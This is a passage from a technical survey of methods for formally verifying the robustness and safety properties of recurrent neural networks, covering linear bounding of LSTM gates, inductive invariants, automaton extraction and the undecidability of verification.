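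Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, so multiplying a quantity by it lets only a fraction through. The forget gate $\sigma(f_t)$ controls how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate $\sigma(i_t)$ how much new information enters, and the output gate $\sigma(o_t)$ how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state.

These equations are harder to bound than ReLUs for two reasons. The sigmoid and tanh are curved, so splitting a neuron into cases makes the linear limits tighter but never exact. The cell also multiplies values that both vary. A product such as $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$ is a surface over two variables, so a verifier has to enclose it between two planes:

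$$A_l x + B_l y + C_l \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; A_u x + B_u y + C_u$$

Horizontal planes at the surface's lowest and highest values are always valid bounds, but like intervals, they discard the dependence on $x$ and $y$. The best sloping planes have no closed form because the surface is in general neither convex nor concave. A verifier also needs many planes. An LSTM with 32 units has three products per unit at each step, so a seven-step sequence has up to 672 products, each of which needs two planes.

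### Finding the planes by search or by formula

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) gave what they believed to be the first robustness guarantees for recurrent networks. The method covers plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs (gated recurrent units, a related design). For each product, POPQORN searches for the two planes by gradient descent, which adjusts their coefficients a little at a time. It then substitutes the planes backward from the output to the inputs, as CROWN does. The planes depend on how much the input may change, so POPQORN repeats the calculation for different amounts until it has narrowed down the largest change it can certify.

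Ko and colleagues cut each MNIST image into strips and fed the network one strip per step. For LSTMs with 32 units, the average results were:

| Steps | Certified change per pixel | Estimate without guarantee | Change found by an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.0765 | 0.2546 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.0924 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.1220 | 0.3148 |

The smallest change that fools the network lies somewhere between the certified value and the attack's value. The latter is about 13 times the former at four steps and 32 times at 14. Attacks needed larger changes on the longer sequences, so the certified value probably fell because the error accumulated, not because the networks were less robust. POPQORN was also slow. Even with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 images took about four hours at four steps and a day at 14.

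POPQORN can also compute a certified bound on changes to a single step, such as one word in a question. In two example questions, the three words with the smallest bounds included "name" in the question about an entity and "mountain" in the question about a location. But these bounds apply to changes in the vector that represents a word, so a certificate does not necessarily cover replacing the word with another.

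*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) introduced a faster method. It derives formulas for the bounding planes case by case over the possible input ranges, so the verifier does not have to search for the planes. The verifier passes a zonotope forward through the network. A zonotope represents the error of each relaxation by one extra vector, so the upper and lower planes must be parallel, whereas POPQORN can give them different slopes.

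On a set of MNIST digits recorded as pen strokes, Cert-RNN nevertheless certified input changes 1.86 times as large as POPQORN did for one plain recurrent network. For one LSTM, Cert-RNN took 2.66 minutes on average and POPQORN took 46.78, about 18 times as long. The paper also gives a figure of 23 times, which does not match these running times. Du and colleagues attribute the better precision to zonotopes, which preserve correlations between variables, and say that POPQORN's interval arithmetic loses them. This explanation is only partly right, because POPQORN's backward substitution also keeps track of shared inputs.

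Other work changes the shape of the set. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) reports that InterZono, a later kind of set, is twice as precise as a zonotope, and proposes a tighter approximation based on truncated prisms. A verifier can also use a single star set, adding the triangle's inequalities and one new multiplier for each unstable neuron instead of splitting the set as the exact method in the previous section does. The set's description then grows with every step.

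### Prover

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, find the planes by linear programming. Their verifier, Prover, first bounds the two variables of a product, so that $(x, y)$ lies in a known rectangle. It picks 100 random points $(x_i, y_i)$ in the rectangle and looks for the lower plane that is closest to the surface at these points:

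$$\min_{A,B,C} \sum_i \Big(\sigma(x_i)\tanh(y_i) - (Ax_i + By_i + C)\Big) \quad\text{with}\quad Ax_i + By_i + C \le \sigma(x_i)\tanh(y_i) \text{ for all } i$$

This linear program has three unknowns, so a solver finishes quickly. But the plane may rise above the surface between the sampled points, which would make a proof unsound. Prover therefore finds the minimum of $\sigma(x)\tanh(y) - (Ax + By + C)$ over the whole rectangle and adds it to $C$. If the plane was too high anywhere, this lowers it until it touches the surface.

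Prover can calculate this smallest value exactly because a smooth function on a rectangle has its minimum at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along the edge is zero, or at an interior point where both slopes are zero. With $s = \sigma(x)$, the interior points must satisfy

$$s\,(1-s)^2\,(s - B) = A^2$$

This equation has at most four solutions, and the edges require solving only quadratic equations, so checking a handful of points is enough. For the product $\sigma(x)\,y$, there is no interior minimum, so only the edges and corners need checking. The random sampling affects the plane's tightness but not its soundness. With more samples, the plane approaches the one with the smallest average gap.

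Because the plane with the smallest average gap isn't always the best for a particular proof, Prover can make five candidates for each plane, one from points in the whole rectangle and four from points in the triangles that its diagonals form. Each candidate is valid on the whole rectangle, and so is any weighted average of them. Gradient descent then adjusts the averaging weights for all the planes in the network together to raise the lower bound on the difference between the scores of the correct class and a rival. POPQORN also uses gradient descent, but it optimizes each plane separately and doesn't take into account the property being verified.

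### One cell by hand

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method on one step of an LSTM with two units, an input $x$ between −1.2 and 1.2 and no earlier state. For simplicity, the four vectors $f$, $i$, $g$ and $o$ are equal, with entries $x$ for unit 1 and $0.5x + 1$ for unit 2. The property to verify is that $h_2$ is always larger than $h_1$. This is true, and the smallest difference is about 0.10, at $x = 1.2$.

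For $h_2 = \sigma(o_2)\tanh(c_2)$, the output gate's input $o_2$ lies between 0.4 and 1.6. The paper prints a range of $[-0.79, 0.62]$ for $c_2$, but this must be a misprint, because the given weights put $c_2$ between 0.23 and 0.77, and the plane in the paper is valid on that range but not on the printed one. With coefficients rounded to two decimals, the planes for the two outputs are

$$h_2 \ge 0.04\,o_2 + 0.46\,c_2 + 0.01, \qquad h_1 \le -0.09\,o_1 + 0.66\,c_1 + 0.14$$

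and those for the two cell states are

$$c_2 \ge 0.07\,i_2 + 0.27\,g_2 + 0.09, \qquad c_1 \le -0.04\,i_1 + 0.38\,g_1 + 0.25$$

Substituting the cell states and then $x$ gives

$$h_2 - h_1 \ge -0.04x - 0.06$$

The right side falls to about −0.10 at $x = 1.2$ (the paper gives −0.11), so the proof fails, even though each plane is the best for its product.

Prover now tunes the planes. The five candidates for the lower plane of $h_2$ include only two different planes, the one above and $0.13\,o_2 + 0.63\,c_2 - 0.17$. Gradient descent gives them total weights of 0.31 and 0.69, which produces

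$$h_2 \ge 0.10\,o_2 + 0.58\,c_2 - 0.11$$

At $x = 1.2$, where the true value of $h_2$ is 0.54, the new plane gives 0.49 and the old one 0.43. At $x = -1.2$ the new plane is worse, giving 0.06 where the old one gives 0.13. Replacing this plane alone would raise the bound on $h_2 - h_1$ only from −0.10 to −0.08. After Prover has tuned the other planes too, the bound is 0.01, which proves the property.

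### Images, speech and movement

Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on ten MNIST images, each cut into seven strips, using an LSTM with 32 units. Prover certified larger changes in every strip, with and without tuning. Both tools certified the smallest changes in the early strips, because errors from those strips pass through more steps. For a change to the first strip, Prover took 65 seconds per image without tuning and 348 seconds with tuning, while POPQORN took 2,160 seconds.

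In the next test, every pixel could change by up to 0.01. The table shows the share of 100 correctly classified images that Prover certified:

| Steps | LSTM layers | Units per layer | Certified, untuned | Certified, tuned | Seconds, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 32 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 128 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
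| 7 | 1 | 32 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

Tuning recovers almost all of the loss from extra layers, but not the loss from extra steps. With tuning, adding two layers did not lower the result, while adding three steps cut it from 91% to 63%. Ryou and colleagues suggest that extra layers give the tuning more planes to adjust, but extra steps do too, so this explanation is incomplete.

Prover was the first verifier to certify realistic speech classifiers. One network, with two LSTM layers of 50 units each, recognised 35 spoken words with 80% accuracy. With tuning, Prover certified 75% of the recordings for noise at −110 decibels relative to the signal and 46% at −100 decibels. Even at −100 decibels the noise is tiny. Its peak is 100,000 times weaker than the loudest part of the recording and smaller than one step of 16-bit audio. On a simpler network for spoken digits, with an average of 14.7 time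 steps, Prover certified recordings with noise up to −70 decibels, where tuning doubled the number certified.

Speech also needs preprocessing, including squares and logarithms, before it reaches the network. When Ryou and colleagues used intervals instead of linear bounds for these operations, the share of spoken digits verified without tuning at −80 decibels fell from 70% to 20%. Much of the precision can therefore be lost before the first recurrent step.

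The largest network, with four LSTM layers of 256 units each, classified six kinds of human movement from sensor data with 88% accuracy. Prover ran faster on this network than on the speech networks because there were fewer other classes to rule out.

### Longer texts

Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska (2024), in *STR-Cert*, used Prover's planes on networks that read text in photographs. They compared two networks that contain LSTMs with a transformer, which predicts all the characters in parallel. All three had between 500,000 and 700,000 parameters. On 1,200 correctly read images from six datasets, the average results were:

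| Network | LSTM layers | Certified at 0.001 | Certified at 0.005 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC decoder | 1 | 97% | 40% | 49 |
| Attention decoder | 2 | 91% | 29% | 92 |
| Transformer | 0 | 97% | 55% | 14 |

For both LSTM networks, the share of texts certified fell sharply above nine characters. The network with two LSTM layers was difficult to certify on texts of 11 or more. The transformer's share fell less because a longer text does not make its computation deeper. Shao and colleagues conclude that larger text-processing networks with several LSTM layers may be infeasible to certify with current methods. The networks differ in ways other than recurrence, so the comparison does not isolate its effect, but the decline with text length is consistent with accumulating error.

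### Splitting the most influential neurons

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can reintroduce case splits on a few neurons. A plain recurrent network with 64 units and 32 steps has 2,048 neurons after unrolling, so it matters which ones the verifier splits. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, published in June 2026, Lin and Hong choose neurons by their influence on the output.

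Their method first computes bounds as POPQORN does. If the proof fails, it collects the neurons whose input range includes both negative and positive values and scores each one with SHAP, which estimates how much each value contributed to a result. It splits the five highest-scoring neurons in time order, because a tighter bound at an early step also tightens all the later ones. After splitting a neuron's range at zero, the method recomputes the bounds for the remaining steps, and the property holds if the proof succeeds in every branch. The method allows at most 31 splits, enough to split all five neurons in every branch.

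In their LSTM experiments, Lin and Hong choose the split point for tanh and the sigmoid that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower limits, since zero may not be the best choice.

The experiments used the first 50 examples of each dataset. CIFAR-10 images were reshaped into sequences of 8 to 32 steps, and MNIST pen strokes had 30 to 45. Lin and Hong increased the allowed change in steps of 0.001 until the ordinary bounds failed, and then tried splitting at that size. The table shows how many of the failed proofs succeeded after splitting:

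| Data | Steps | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | tanh, 16 units | tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 24 of 43 | 32 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 18 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| MNIST strokes | 30 | 20 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| MNIST strokes | 45 | 5 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Splitting helps less as the sequence grows, because the same few splits remove a smaller part of the accumulated error. The gains are also smaller than the success counts suggest, because a success only requires splitting to work at the first perturbation size where the ordinary bounds fail, which may be just 0.001 beyond the last size they could certify.

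Small LSTMs showed a similar decline. With eight units, splitting completed 38 of 49 failed proofs at two steps but only 15 of 50 at seven, because each added step introduces four more gates to relax.

Splitting always took longer than computing the bounds once, and the slowdown was consistently larger for tanh than for ReLU. Scoring the neurons took about the same time for both. The difference came from the branches, where a split ReLU is a straight line but tanh is still curved, so the verifier has to calculate new bounds for it.

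## Proofs that hold for every sequence length

A recurrent network resembles a program with a loop because every step applies the same calculation to a stored state and a new input. To prove something about a loop, program verifiers usually look for an inductive invariant, a condition on the state that holds at the start and that every pass preserves. Such a condition holds after any number of passes, so if it also rules out every bad state, the program never reaches one. These checks don't get larger when the loop runs longer.

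The difficulty is finding a suitable invariant. RnnVerify, the tool that Jacoby and colleagues published in 2020, searches for one automatically in recurrent ReLU networks.

### Two queries about a single step

RnnVerify turns the recurrent network into a feedforward "snapshot" of one unspecified step. It replaces each memory unit, which stores a neuron's value for the next step, with an ordinary input. It also adds an input $t$ for the step number and constrains the memory inputs with a candidate invariant that may depend on $t$. The snapshot has only one more neuron than the original network.

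A feedforward verifier then checks, with two queries, whether a step that starts inside the invariant can end outside it and whether such a step can produce an unwanted output. If both answers are no, and the invariant holds at the first step, the property is proved.

Take the toy network from the section on unrolling, $h_t = \max(0,\ h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with inputs between −3 and 3. The question is again whether the output can reach 16 within five steps. Let $m$ be the stored value at the start of step $t$, and let the candidate invariant be

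$$m \le 3(t-1)$$

At step 1 the stored value is 0, so the invariant holds. The first query tests whether $\max(0, m + x)$ can exceed $3t$, the limit for the next step. It cannot, because $m + x \le 3(t-1) + 3 = 3t$. The second query adds the condition $1 \le t \le 5$ and tests whether $\max(0, m + x)$ can reach 16. It cannot, because the stored value is at most 12 through step 5, so the output is at most 15.

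The horizon appears only in the second query. Changing it from 5 to 180 changes one number and leaves the network the same size. The answer would also change, because the output can reach 16 at step 6. The same invariant works without any horizon for the property that the output never exceeds $3t$.

The snapshot is an over-approximation because the invariant can include memory values that no input sequence produces. A "yes" to the second query may therefore be a false alarm.

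### Searching for a slope

RnnVerify looks for limits of the form $\alpha_l (t-1) \le m \le \alpha_u (t-1)$, because most feedforward verifiers accept linear constraints. When there is a single memory unit, it uses binary search to look for each slope. If the first query fails, the upper limit is too tight and the slope must increase. If the first query succeeds but the second fails, the limit is too loose and the slope must decrease. If the remaining range becomes tiny and no slope has worked, the tool stops without an answer.

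Suppose the search for the toy network's upper slope starts with the range from −100 to 100. The first candidate, 0, fails the first query. The next four, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, pass it but allow outputs of up to 203, 103, 53 and 28 at step 5. The sixth candidate, 3.125, allows at most 15.5 and completes the proof.

Linear limits do not work for every network. If the toy network doubled its state, so that $h_t = \max(0,\ 2h_{t-1} + x_t)$, no slope would pass the first query. At step 2 the stored value may be as large as $\alpha$, so the new state can reach $2\alpha + 3$, which exceeds the invariant's limit of $2\alpha$.

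A network that halves its state has the opposite problem:

$$h_t = \max\left(0,\ \tfrac12 h_{t-1} + x_t\right)$$

With inputs of at most 3, this state never reaches 6. But the smallest slope that passes the first query is 3, so the bound on the output at step $t$ is $1.5(t-1) + 3$, which keeps growing. RnnVerify's method can therefore prove that the output stays below 10 for up to five steps, but not for six, where the bound is 10.5.

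### Several memory units

When a network has one memory unit in each of several layers, RnnVerify works through the layers in order and uses the limits for earlier layers to prove those for later ones. Jacoby and colleagues illustrate this with a second running total that adds up the outputs of the first over five steps. They give $9(t-1)$ as the limit on its stored value. This limit is true for all five steps but not inductive, because at step 4 the second total may start at 27 and receive 12, which gives 39 and exceeds the next step's limit of 36. The smallest slope that makes the limit inductive over all five steps is 15, because the second total can receive 15 at step 5. That slope allows an output of 75, so it cannot prove the example's property that the output stays below 60, although the true maximum is 45.

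Units in the same layer are harder because each one's limit can depend on all the others. Another example in the paper has two units, $u$ and $v$:

$$u_t = \max(0,\ u_{t-1} + v_{t-1} - x_t), \qquad v_t = \max(0,\ -u_{t-1} + v_{t-1} + x_t)$$

The inputs again lie between −3 and 3, and the horizon is three steps. An upper slope of 8 for $u$ passes the first query if $v$ always stays at 0. But $v$ can be positive and needs a slope of 3. With that slope, $u$ can reach $16 + 6 + 3 = 25$ at step 3, which is more than the 24 that its own limit allows. Correcting one slope has broken the other. (The paper raises the slope for $v$ to 2, which is too small for $v$ and would not yet break the limit for $u$.)

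In this example, the slope for $u$ must be at least $3t$ at every step $t$ that the proof covers. A proof for three steps needs a slope of at least 9, and a proof for 20 steps needs at least 60. Because the invariant depends on the number of steps, a proof for 20 steps does not extend to longer sequences.

RnnVerify uses a mixed-integer linear program to find all the slopes of a layer at once. The slopes are the unknowns, the constraints require every limit to hold at each step up to the horizon, and the solver minimizes the gaps between upper and lower slopes. If the resulting invariant is too weak to prove the property, the tool requires slightly tighter slopes and solves again, up to a fixed number of rounds.

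This program contains every time step, which the method was designed to avoid, but it covers only one layer at a time and was never the slowest part in the experiments. For long horizons, Jacoby and colleagues suggest including only some of the time steps. This is safe because the first query would still catch an invalid invariant.

### Results on speaker recognition

The experiments used the six speaker-recognition networks described earlier, each with about 220 neurons and one or two recurrent layers. Each query tested whether changing each input value by up to 0.01 at every step could make the second most likely speaker overtake the first. With six networks, 25 inputs and every horizon from 2 to 20 steps, there were 2,850 queries.

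RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them, or 67%, and the other 931 were inconclusive. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the longest 5,701 seconds. About 85% of the total time went into checking invariants with the feedforward verifier. The table shows how many of the 25 queries the tool proved for each network at four of the horizons:

| Memory units in the recurrent layers | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
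|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 and 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 and 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| 4 and 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two smallest networks account for half of the proofs. The tool proved 51% of the queries on the other four networks, and only 13% on the network with eight memory units. Jacoby and colleagues attribute the decline to the linear limits, which grow over time while the neurons' actual values usually increase little. The halving network above behaves the same way. The counts change little after ten steps, perhaps because the memory units in the remaining queries stay near zero, where a very small slope is enough.

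RnnVerify's advantage in speed is clearer. On a smaller network, it proved the 180-step query in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool RNSVerify had not finished the same query after 24 hours. On the network with a single layer of two memory units, RnnVerify's average time rose only from 5.6 seconds at five steps to 8.6 seconds at 20.

These tests are far from real speech recognition. Each recurrent layer had at most eight memory units, whereas the incomplete verifiers in the previous section handled layers of 256. Unlike recorded speech, the 25 inputs were constant over time before the perturbation. Every query also had a stated maximum horizon.

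### Invariants without a time variable

To prove a property for every sequence length, the verifier needs an invariant that does not depend on $t$. This is a fixed set $S$ of hidden states that contains the starting state. From any state in $S$, every allowed input must lead to a state in $S$ and produce no unwanted output. For the halving network, the states from 0 to 6 form such a set, because $6/2 + 3 = 6$, so the output never reaches 10, however long the sequence is. For the original toy network, no bounded set works, because five more inputs of 3 always raise the total by 15.

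An obvious way to find $S$ is to start from the initial state and keep adding whatever the next step can reach. On the halving network, this gives the ranges from 0 to 3, 0 to 4.5, 0 to 5.25 and so on, which approach 6 without reaching it. Program analysers often force such a search to end by widening, which means enlarging the set more than necessary. One form of widening drops any limit that keeps moving, which here would remove the upper limit and leave all the non-negative numbers. Every step preserves this set, but it proves nothing about the output.

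Zhang and colleagues use an intermediate method to study a seven-unit network that judges the direction of moving dots. They start with a polytope of hidden states and compute its image, the set of states reachable in one more step. If the image lies inside the polytope, the polytope is an invariant. If not, they move each face outwards, without tilting it, until the polytope contains the image, then cut the result down to the smallest box that contains both the old polytope and its image. They repeat this until the polytope stops growing or includes states that might lead to a wrong decision. If it includes such states, they take one exact step and try again from there.

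Joining the sets with their convex hull would be tighter, but it would take more computation and the iteration might never converge. Standard widening guarantees convergence, but the resulting set could be too coarse.

The invariants hold only while the limits on the input stay the same. The dots task starts with ten fixed steps that can be computed in advance, followed by a stimulus phase and a response phase of 50 steps each. These two phases therefore need separate invariants. An invariant for the stimulus phase would hold however long the stimulus lasted. But all the queries used the same 110-step schedule, and the method used invariants mainly to reduce computation, since it can stop following a polytope once a safe invariant contains it.

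The first property is that the network decides correctly when all the evidence supports the same decision and lies within a given range. Of the 11 queries that intervals could not settle, the invariant method settled eight and exact polytopes alone settled four. Exact star sets settled only the three on which the invariant method failed, taking about half a second each. In those three queries, the polytopes had too many faces. Star sets handle many faces better, but checking whether one set contains another requires converting them back to polytopes.

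A second property is that a single contrary sample early in the stimulus cannot reverse the decision. For this property, star sets solved more queries than invariants, 29 of 48 against 23. Star sets took an average of 30 seconds per solved query, compared with 804 seconds for invariants.

The proofs also have a gap because the polytope calculations use rounded arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues believe the rounding errors are insignificant but do not bound them. Spacer, a model checker that uses exact arithmetic, needed more than 20 hours for variants of the first property.

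### Searching from both ends

A newer method by Hosseini and colleagues (2025) looks for invariants without a time variable in systems where recurrent agents act in an environment. Each invariant is a set of pairs of an environment state and a hidden state. The method runs two searches side by side.

The "minimal" search starts from the initial states and adds the states reachable at each step. It succeeds when a step adds no new states. It would run forever on the halving network.

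The "maximal" search starts from all possible states and repeatedly applies the step to the whole set. After $t$ steps, every run is in the resulting set, whatever its starting state. If that set is safe, the method only has to check the first $t$ steps directly. Suppose the halving network's state can be anything from 0 to 100. Over five steps, the upper limit falls to 53, 29.5, 17.75, 11.9 and then 8.9, so the state is below 10 after five steps from any start. Starting from zero, the state reaches at most about 5.8 in the first five steps, so it never reaches 10.

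The maximal search works when the effect of a system's starting state gradually fades. It fails on a network that stores its state unchanged, because the set never shrinks. The minimal search proves that case immediately.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on controllers that balance a pole on a cart. Each run starts with the cart in the centre and the pole upright. The property requires the pole's angle to stay within a limit and the cart to stay within one unit of the centre forever, and they tested it with four angle limits. A controller with one recurrent layer of 16 units violated the property for all four limits, and the tool found each violation in under three seconds. The tool proved that a controller with two layers of 16 units satisfies the property for all four limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each.

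A controller with a single layer of 32 units was harder to verify, and two of its four queries reached the 10,000-second time limit. The published table lists the strictest angle limit as proved in 41 seconds. That proof would also establish the other three limits, so the timeouts are hard to reconcile with it. As in the earlier pendulum experiments, the proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the physics.

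The method can also disprove properties of the form "the pendulum eventually swings upright" by finding a run that returns to an earlier state, including the hidden state, without having reached the goal. The system can then repeat this loop forever. A finite run without such a loop would not disprove the property, because the pendulum might still swing upright later.

Neither search is guaranteed to end, so the tool stops after a set number of steps and may return "unknown". The next section explains why no algorithm can avoid this in general.

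### Learning a finite automaton

Another approach replaces the network with a finite automaton, a simpler model with no fixed sequence length. An automaton has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it reads each symbol, and accepts or rejects a word according to the state it ends in. Standard algorithms can check a property of an automaton for words of every length.

*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) applies this to networks that read words over a finite alphabet and output yes or no. The property is an automaton $A$ that accepts every word for which "yes" is allowed. For example, a network might recognise XML documents, and $A$ might reject any text in which an opening tag has no matching closing tag after it.

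The method uses L*, a learning algorithm by Dana Angluin, as follows:

1. L* runs the network on chosen words and proposes an automaton $H$ that agrees with all the answers so far.
2. A standard algorithm checks whether $A$ accepts every word that $H$ accepts.
3. If it finds a word that only $H$ accepts, the network reads that word. If the network accepts it too, the word is a real counterexample. If not, L* uses it to correct $H$.
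4. If step 2 finds no such word, the method tests whether $H$ accepts every word that the network accepts, using random words. A disagreement leads to a new $H$. Otherwise the method reports "property satisfied".

The report in step 4 would be a proof if both inclusions were certain:

$$L(\text{network}) \subseteq L(H) \subseteq L(A)$$

Here $L(\cdot)$ is the set of accepted words. The second inclusion is proved for words of every length, but the first rests on a random sample. The method guarantees that, with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, a random word is wrongly accepted with probability less than $\varepsilon$.

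This guarantee is weakest for long words. The sampling procedure stops after each symbol with a fixed probability $p$, so the probability of drawing a long word falls exponentially with its length. If $p = 0.01$, the average length is 99, and only about four words in 100,000 are longer than 1,000 symbols. With $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, the value used in the experiments, the network could wrongly accept every word longer than 1,000 symbols and still satisfy the guarantee.

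More sampling cannot fully solve the problem, because some networks have no exact finite automaton. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) states that a finite automaton can represent a network's accepted words exactly only if all possible words fall into finitely many classes. Two words are in the same class if the network always gives the same answer for both when the same symbols are appended to each.

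The toy network violates this condition. Let the symbols "up" and "down" stand for inputs of 1 and −1, and let the network output yes when its total is positive. Every total forms its own class. For example, six more "downs" leave a total of 7 positive but reduce a total of 6 to 0. An automaton that counts correctly only up to 100 misclassifies 101 "ups" followed by 100 "downs", because the network's total is 1 and the automaton's is 0. With $p = 0.01$, only about one random word in a million takes the total above 100.

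The method is much better at finding errors, because it confirms each counterexample on the network itself. Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained 30 LSTM networks to imitate random automata and checked 138 properties, with a limit of ten minutes each:

| Method | Properties found violated | Average seconds | Average length of counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing only | 122 | 92 | 111 |
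| Learn an automaton first, then check it | 30 | 444 | 7 |
| Learn and check together | 109 | 21 | 11 |

Random testing found the most violations, but its counterexamples were about ten times as long. Short counterexamples are easier to interpret, and the automaton often shows how to extend them. In 81 of the 109 cases, the counterexample contained or touched a loop in the automaton that could be repeated many times while the network still made an error. One network wrongly accepted the word *abcee* and continued to do so with *abce* repeated up to 100 times.

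An automaton could support a real proof if it over-approximated the network. One way to build it is to divide the hidden states into small boxes, treat each box as a state, and allow every transition that bound propagation cannot rule out. The boxes reachable from the start then form an inductive invariant. But with ten intervals per unit, a network with seven hidden units needs ten million boxes, and one with 64 units needs $10^{64}$.

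### Estimates in place of proofs

The 2026 paper *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* considers both routes impractical for the recurrent agents it studies. It argues that precise invariants are hard to compute and often too conservative, and that the computation needed to extract automata grows exponentially with the number of hidden units. Any method that encloses the hidden states in boxes can also report violations that the agent would never commit, because most combinations of values inside a box may never occur in a real run.

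The paper's method, RNN-ProVe, gives a probabilistic estimate of how common violations are rather than a proof. It first trains a classifier to recognise hidden states that the agent can reach, using states recorded while the agent runs. It then samples hidden states, keeps those that the classifier accepts, and counts how many lead to an unwanted action for a given observation. The estimate is meant to lie within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1 - \delta$. As with the random test in step 4 above, finding no violations would not rule out rare ones. The result also depends on how well the classifier separates reachable states from unreachable ones.

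## Why no algorithm verifies all recurrent networks

Every method in the previous section can stop without an answer, and no method can always give one. A recurrent ReLU network can run any computer program. A verifier that answered every query about such networks could therefore determine whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

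A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It has an endless tape of cells, a head that stands on one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. A fixed table of rules maps the current state and the symbol under the head to the symbol the head writes, the direction it moves (left or right), and the next state. The machine halts when it enters a final state. Turing machines can compute anything that an ordinary program can. Two tape symbols, 0 and 1, are enough, because groups of them can stand for other symbols, including a blank.

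The halting problem asks whether a given machine, started on a given tape, ever halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. Suppose a program $H$ could. Someone could then write a program $D$ that reads the text of any program and uses $H$ to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. If it does, $D$ runs forever, and if it doesn't, $D$ halts. Given its own text, $D$ would halt exactly when it does not halt, so $H$ cannot exist. Problems that no algorithm can settle in every case are called undecidable.

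### A tape in one number

A network has a fixed number of neurons, while a tape can hold any number of symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag got around this in 1991 by storing the symbols as the digits of a single number, and so showed that recurrent networks can simulate every Turing machine. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, use a version in base 4, where the bit 0 becomes the digit 1 and the bit 1 becomes the digit 3. A word $u_1 u_2 \dots u_n$ is stored as

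$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2u_i + 1}{4^i}$$

For example, the word 101 has the digits 3, 1 and 3, so $x = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64$.

Two ReLUs read the first bit:

$$b = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 3)$$

For $x = 55/64$ they give 23/16 and 7/16, so $b = 1$. To remove this bit, the network computes $4x - (2b + 1) = 55/16 - 3 = 7/16$, the code for the remaining word, 01. Repeating this reads a 0 and leaves 3/4, the code for 1. To add a bit $b$ at the front, the network computes the reverse, $(x + 2b + 1)/4$, which with $b = 1$ turns 7/16 back into 55/64.

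The formula for $b$ works on every tape because no code lies between 1/2 and 3/4, where $b$ rises from 0 to 1. If the first digit is 1, then $x$ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, where $b$ is exactly 0. If the first digit is 3, then $x$ lies between 3/4 and 1, where $b$ is exactly 1.

Plain binary has no such gap between tapes that start with 0 and tapes that start with 1. The tapes 0111… and 1000… both give the number 1/2, so the number does not determine the tape. Reading the first bit would also require a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at 1/2, which ReLU networks cannot compute because they compute only continuous functions.

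The base can vary. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) encodes 0 and 1 as the digits 1 and 3 in base ten, so the word 101 becomes 0.313 and the stored symbols are easy to see.

### One machine step

The network needs two such numbers because the head can move both ways. The number $x$ encodes the cell under the head and everything to its right, and $y$ encodes the cells to its left, starting with the nearest. Moving the head then only transfers a digit from the front of one number to the front of the other.

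Suppose $x = 55/64$ and $y = 7/16$, and the rule for the current state is to replace the 1 under the head with a 0 and move right. The network removes the first bit of $x$ and puts a 0 at the front of $y$:

$$x' = 4x - 3 = \tfrac{7}{16}, \qquad y' = \frac{y + 1}{4} = \tfrac{23}{64}$$

The new $y$ is the code for 001, as it should be.

A few neurons with the value 0 or 1 can record the machine's state. To apply the right rule, the network can compute the result of every rule and keep only one. If $v$ lies between 0 and 1 and $s$ is 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(v + s - 1)$ equals $v$ when $s = 1$ and 0 when $s = 0$. Setting $s$ to 1 for the rule that applies and to 0 for the others makes the unwanted results 0.

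Verifying recurrent networks is undecidable because they can simulate any Turing machine from any starting tape. A verifier that could always determine whether the neuron for the machine's final state ever becomes 1 would solve the halting problem. The query involves a single starting state rather than a range of inputs, and the network can be run for any number of steps, so the only difficulty is that the run may never end.

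Even for one fixed network, no algorithm can tell, for every starting state, whether the network ever reaches the final state. Bournez and colleagues point out that one fixed network can simulate every Turing machine, because a universal Turing machine runs any program written on its tape.

If a recurrent ReLU network violates a property, a tool that unrolls it for one step, then two, then three will eventually find the violation. But no algorithm can always confirm that there is no violation. It follows that some safe networks have no inductive invariant that can be written with linear inequalities, "and" and "or". If every safe network had one, a program could check each possible invariant in turn while also searching for violations, and one of the two searches would always succeed.

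### Starting states that encode no tape

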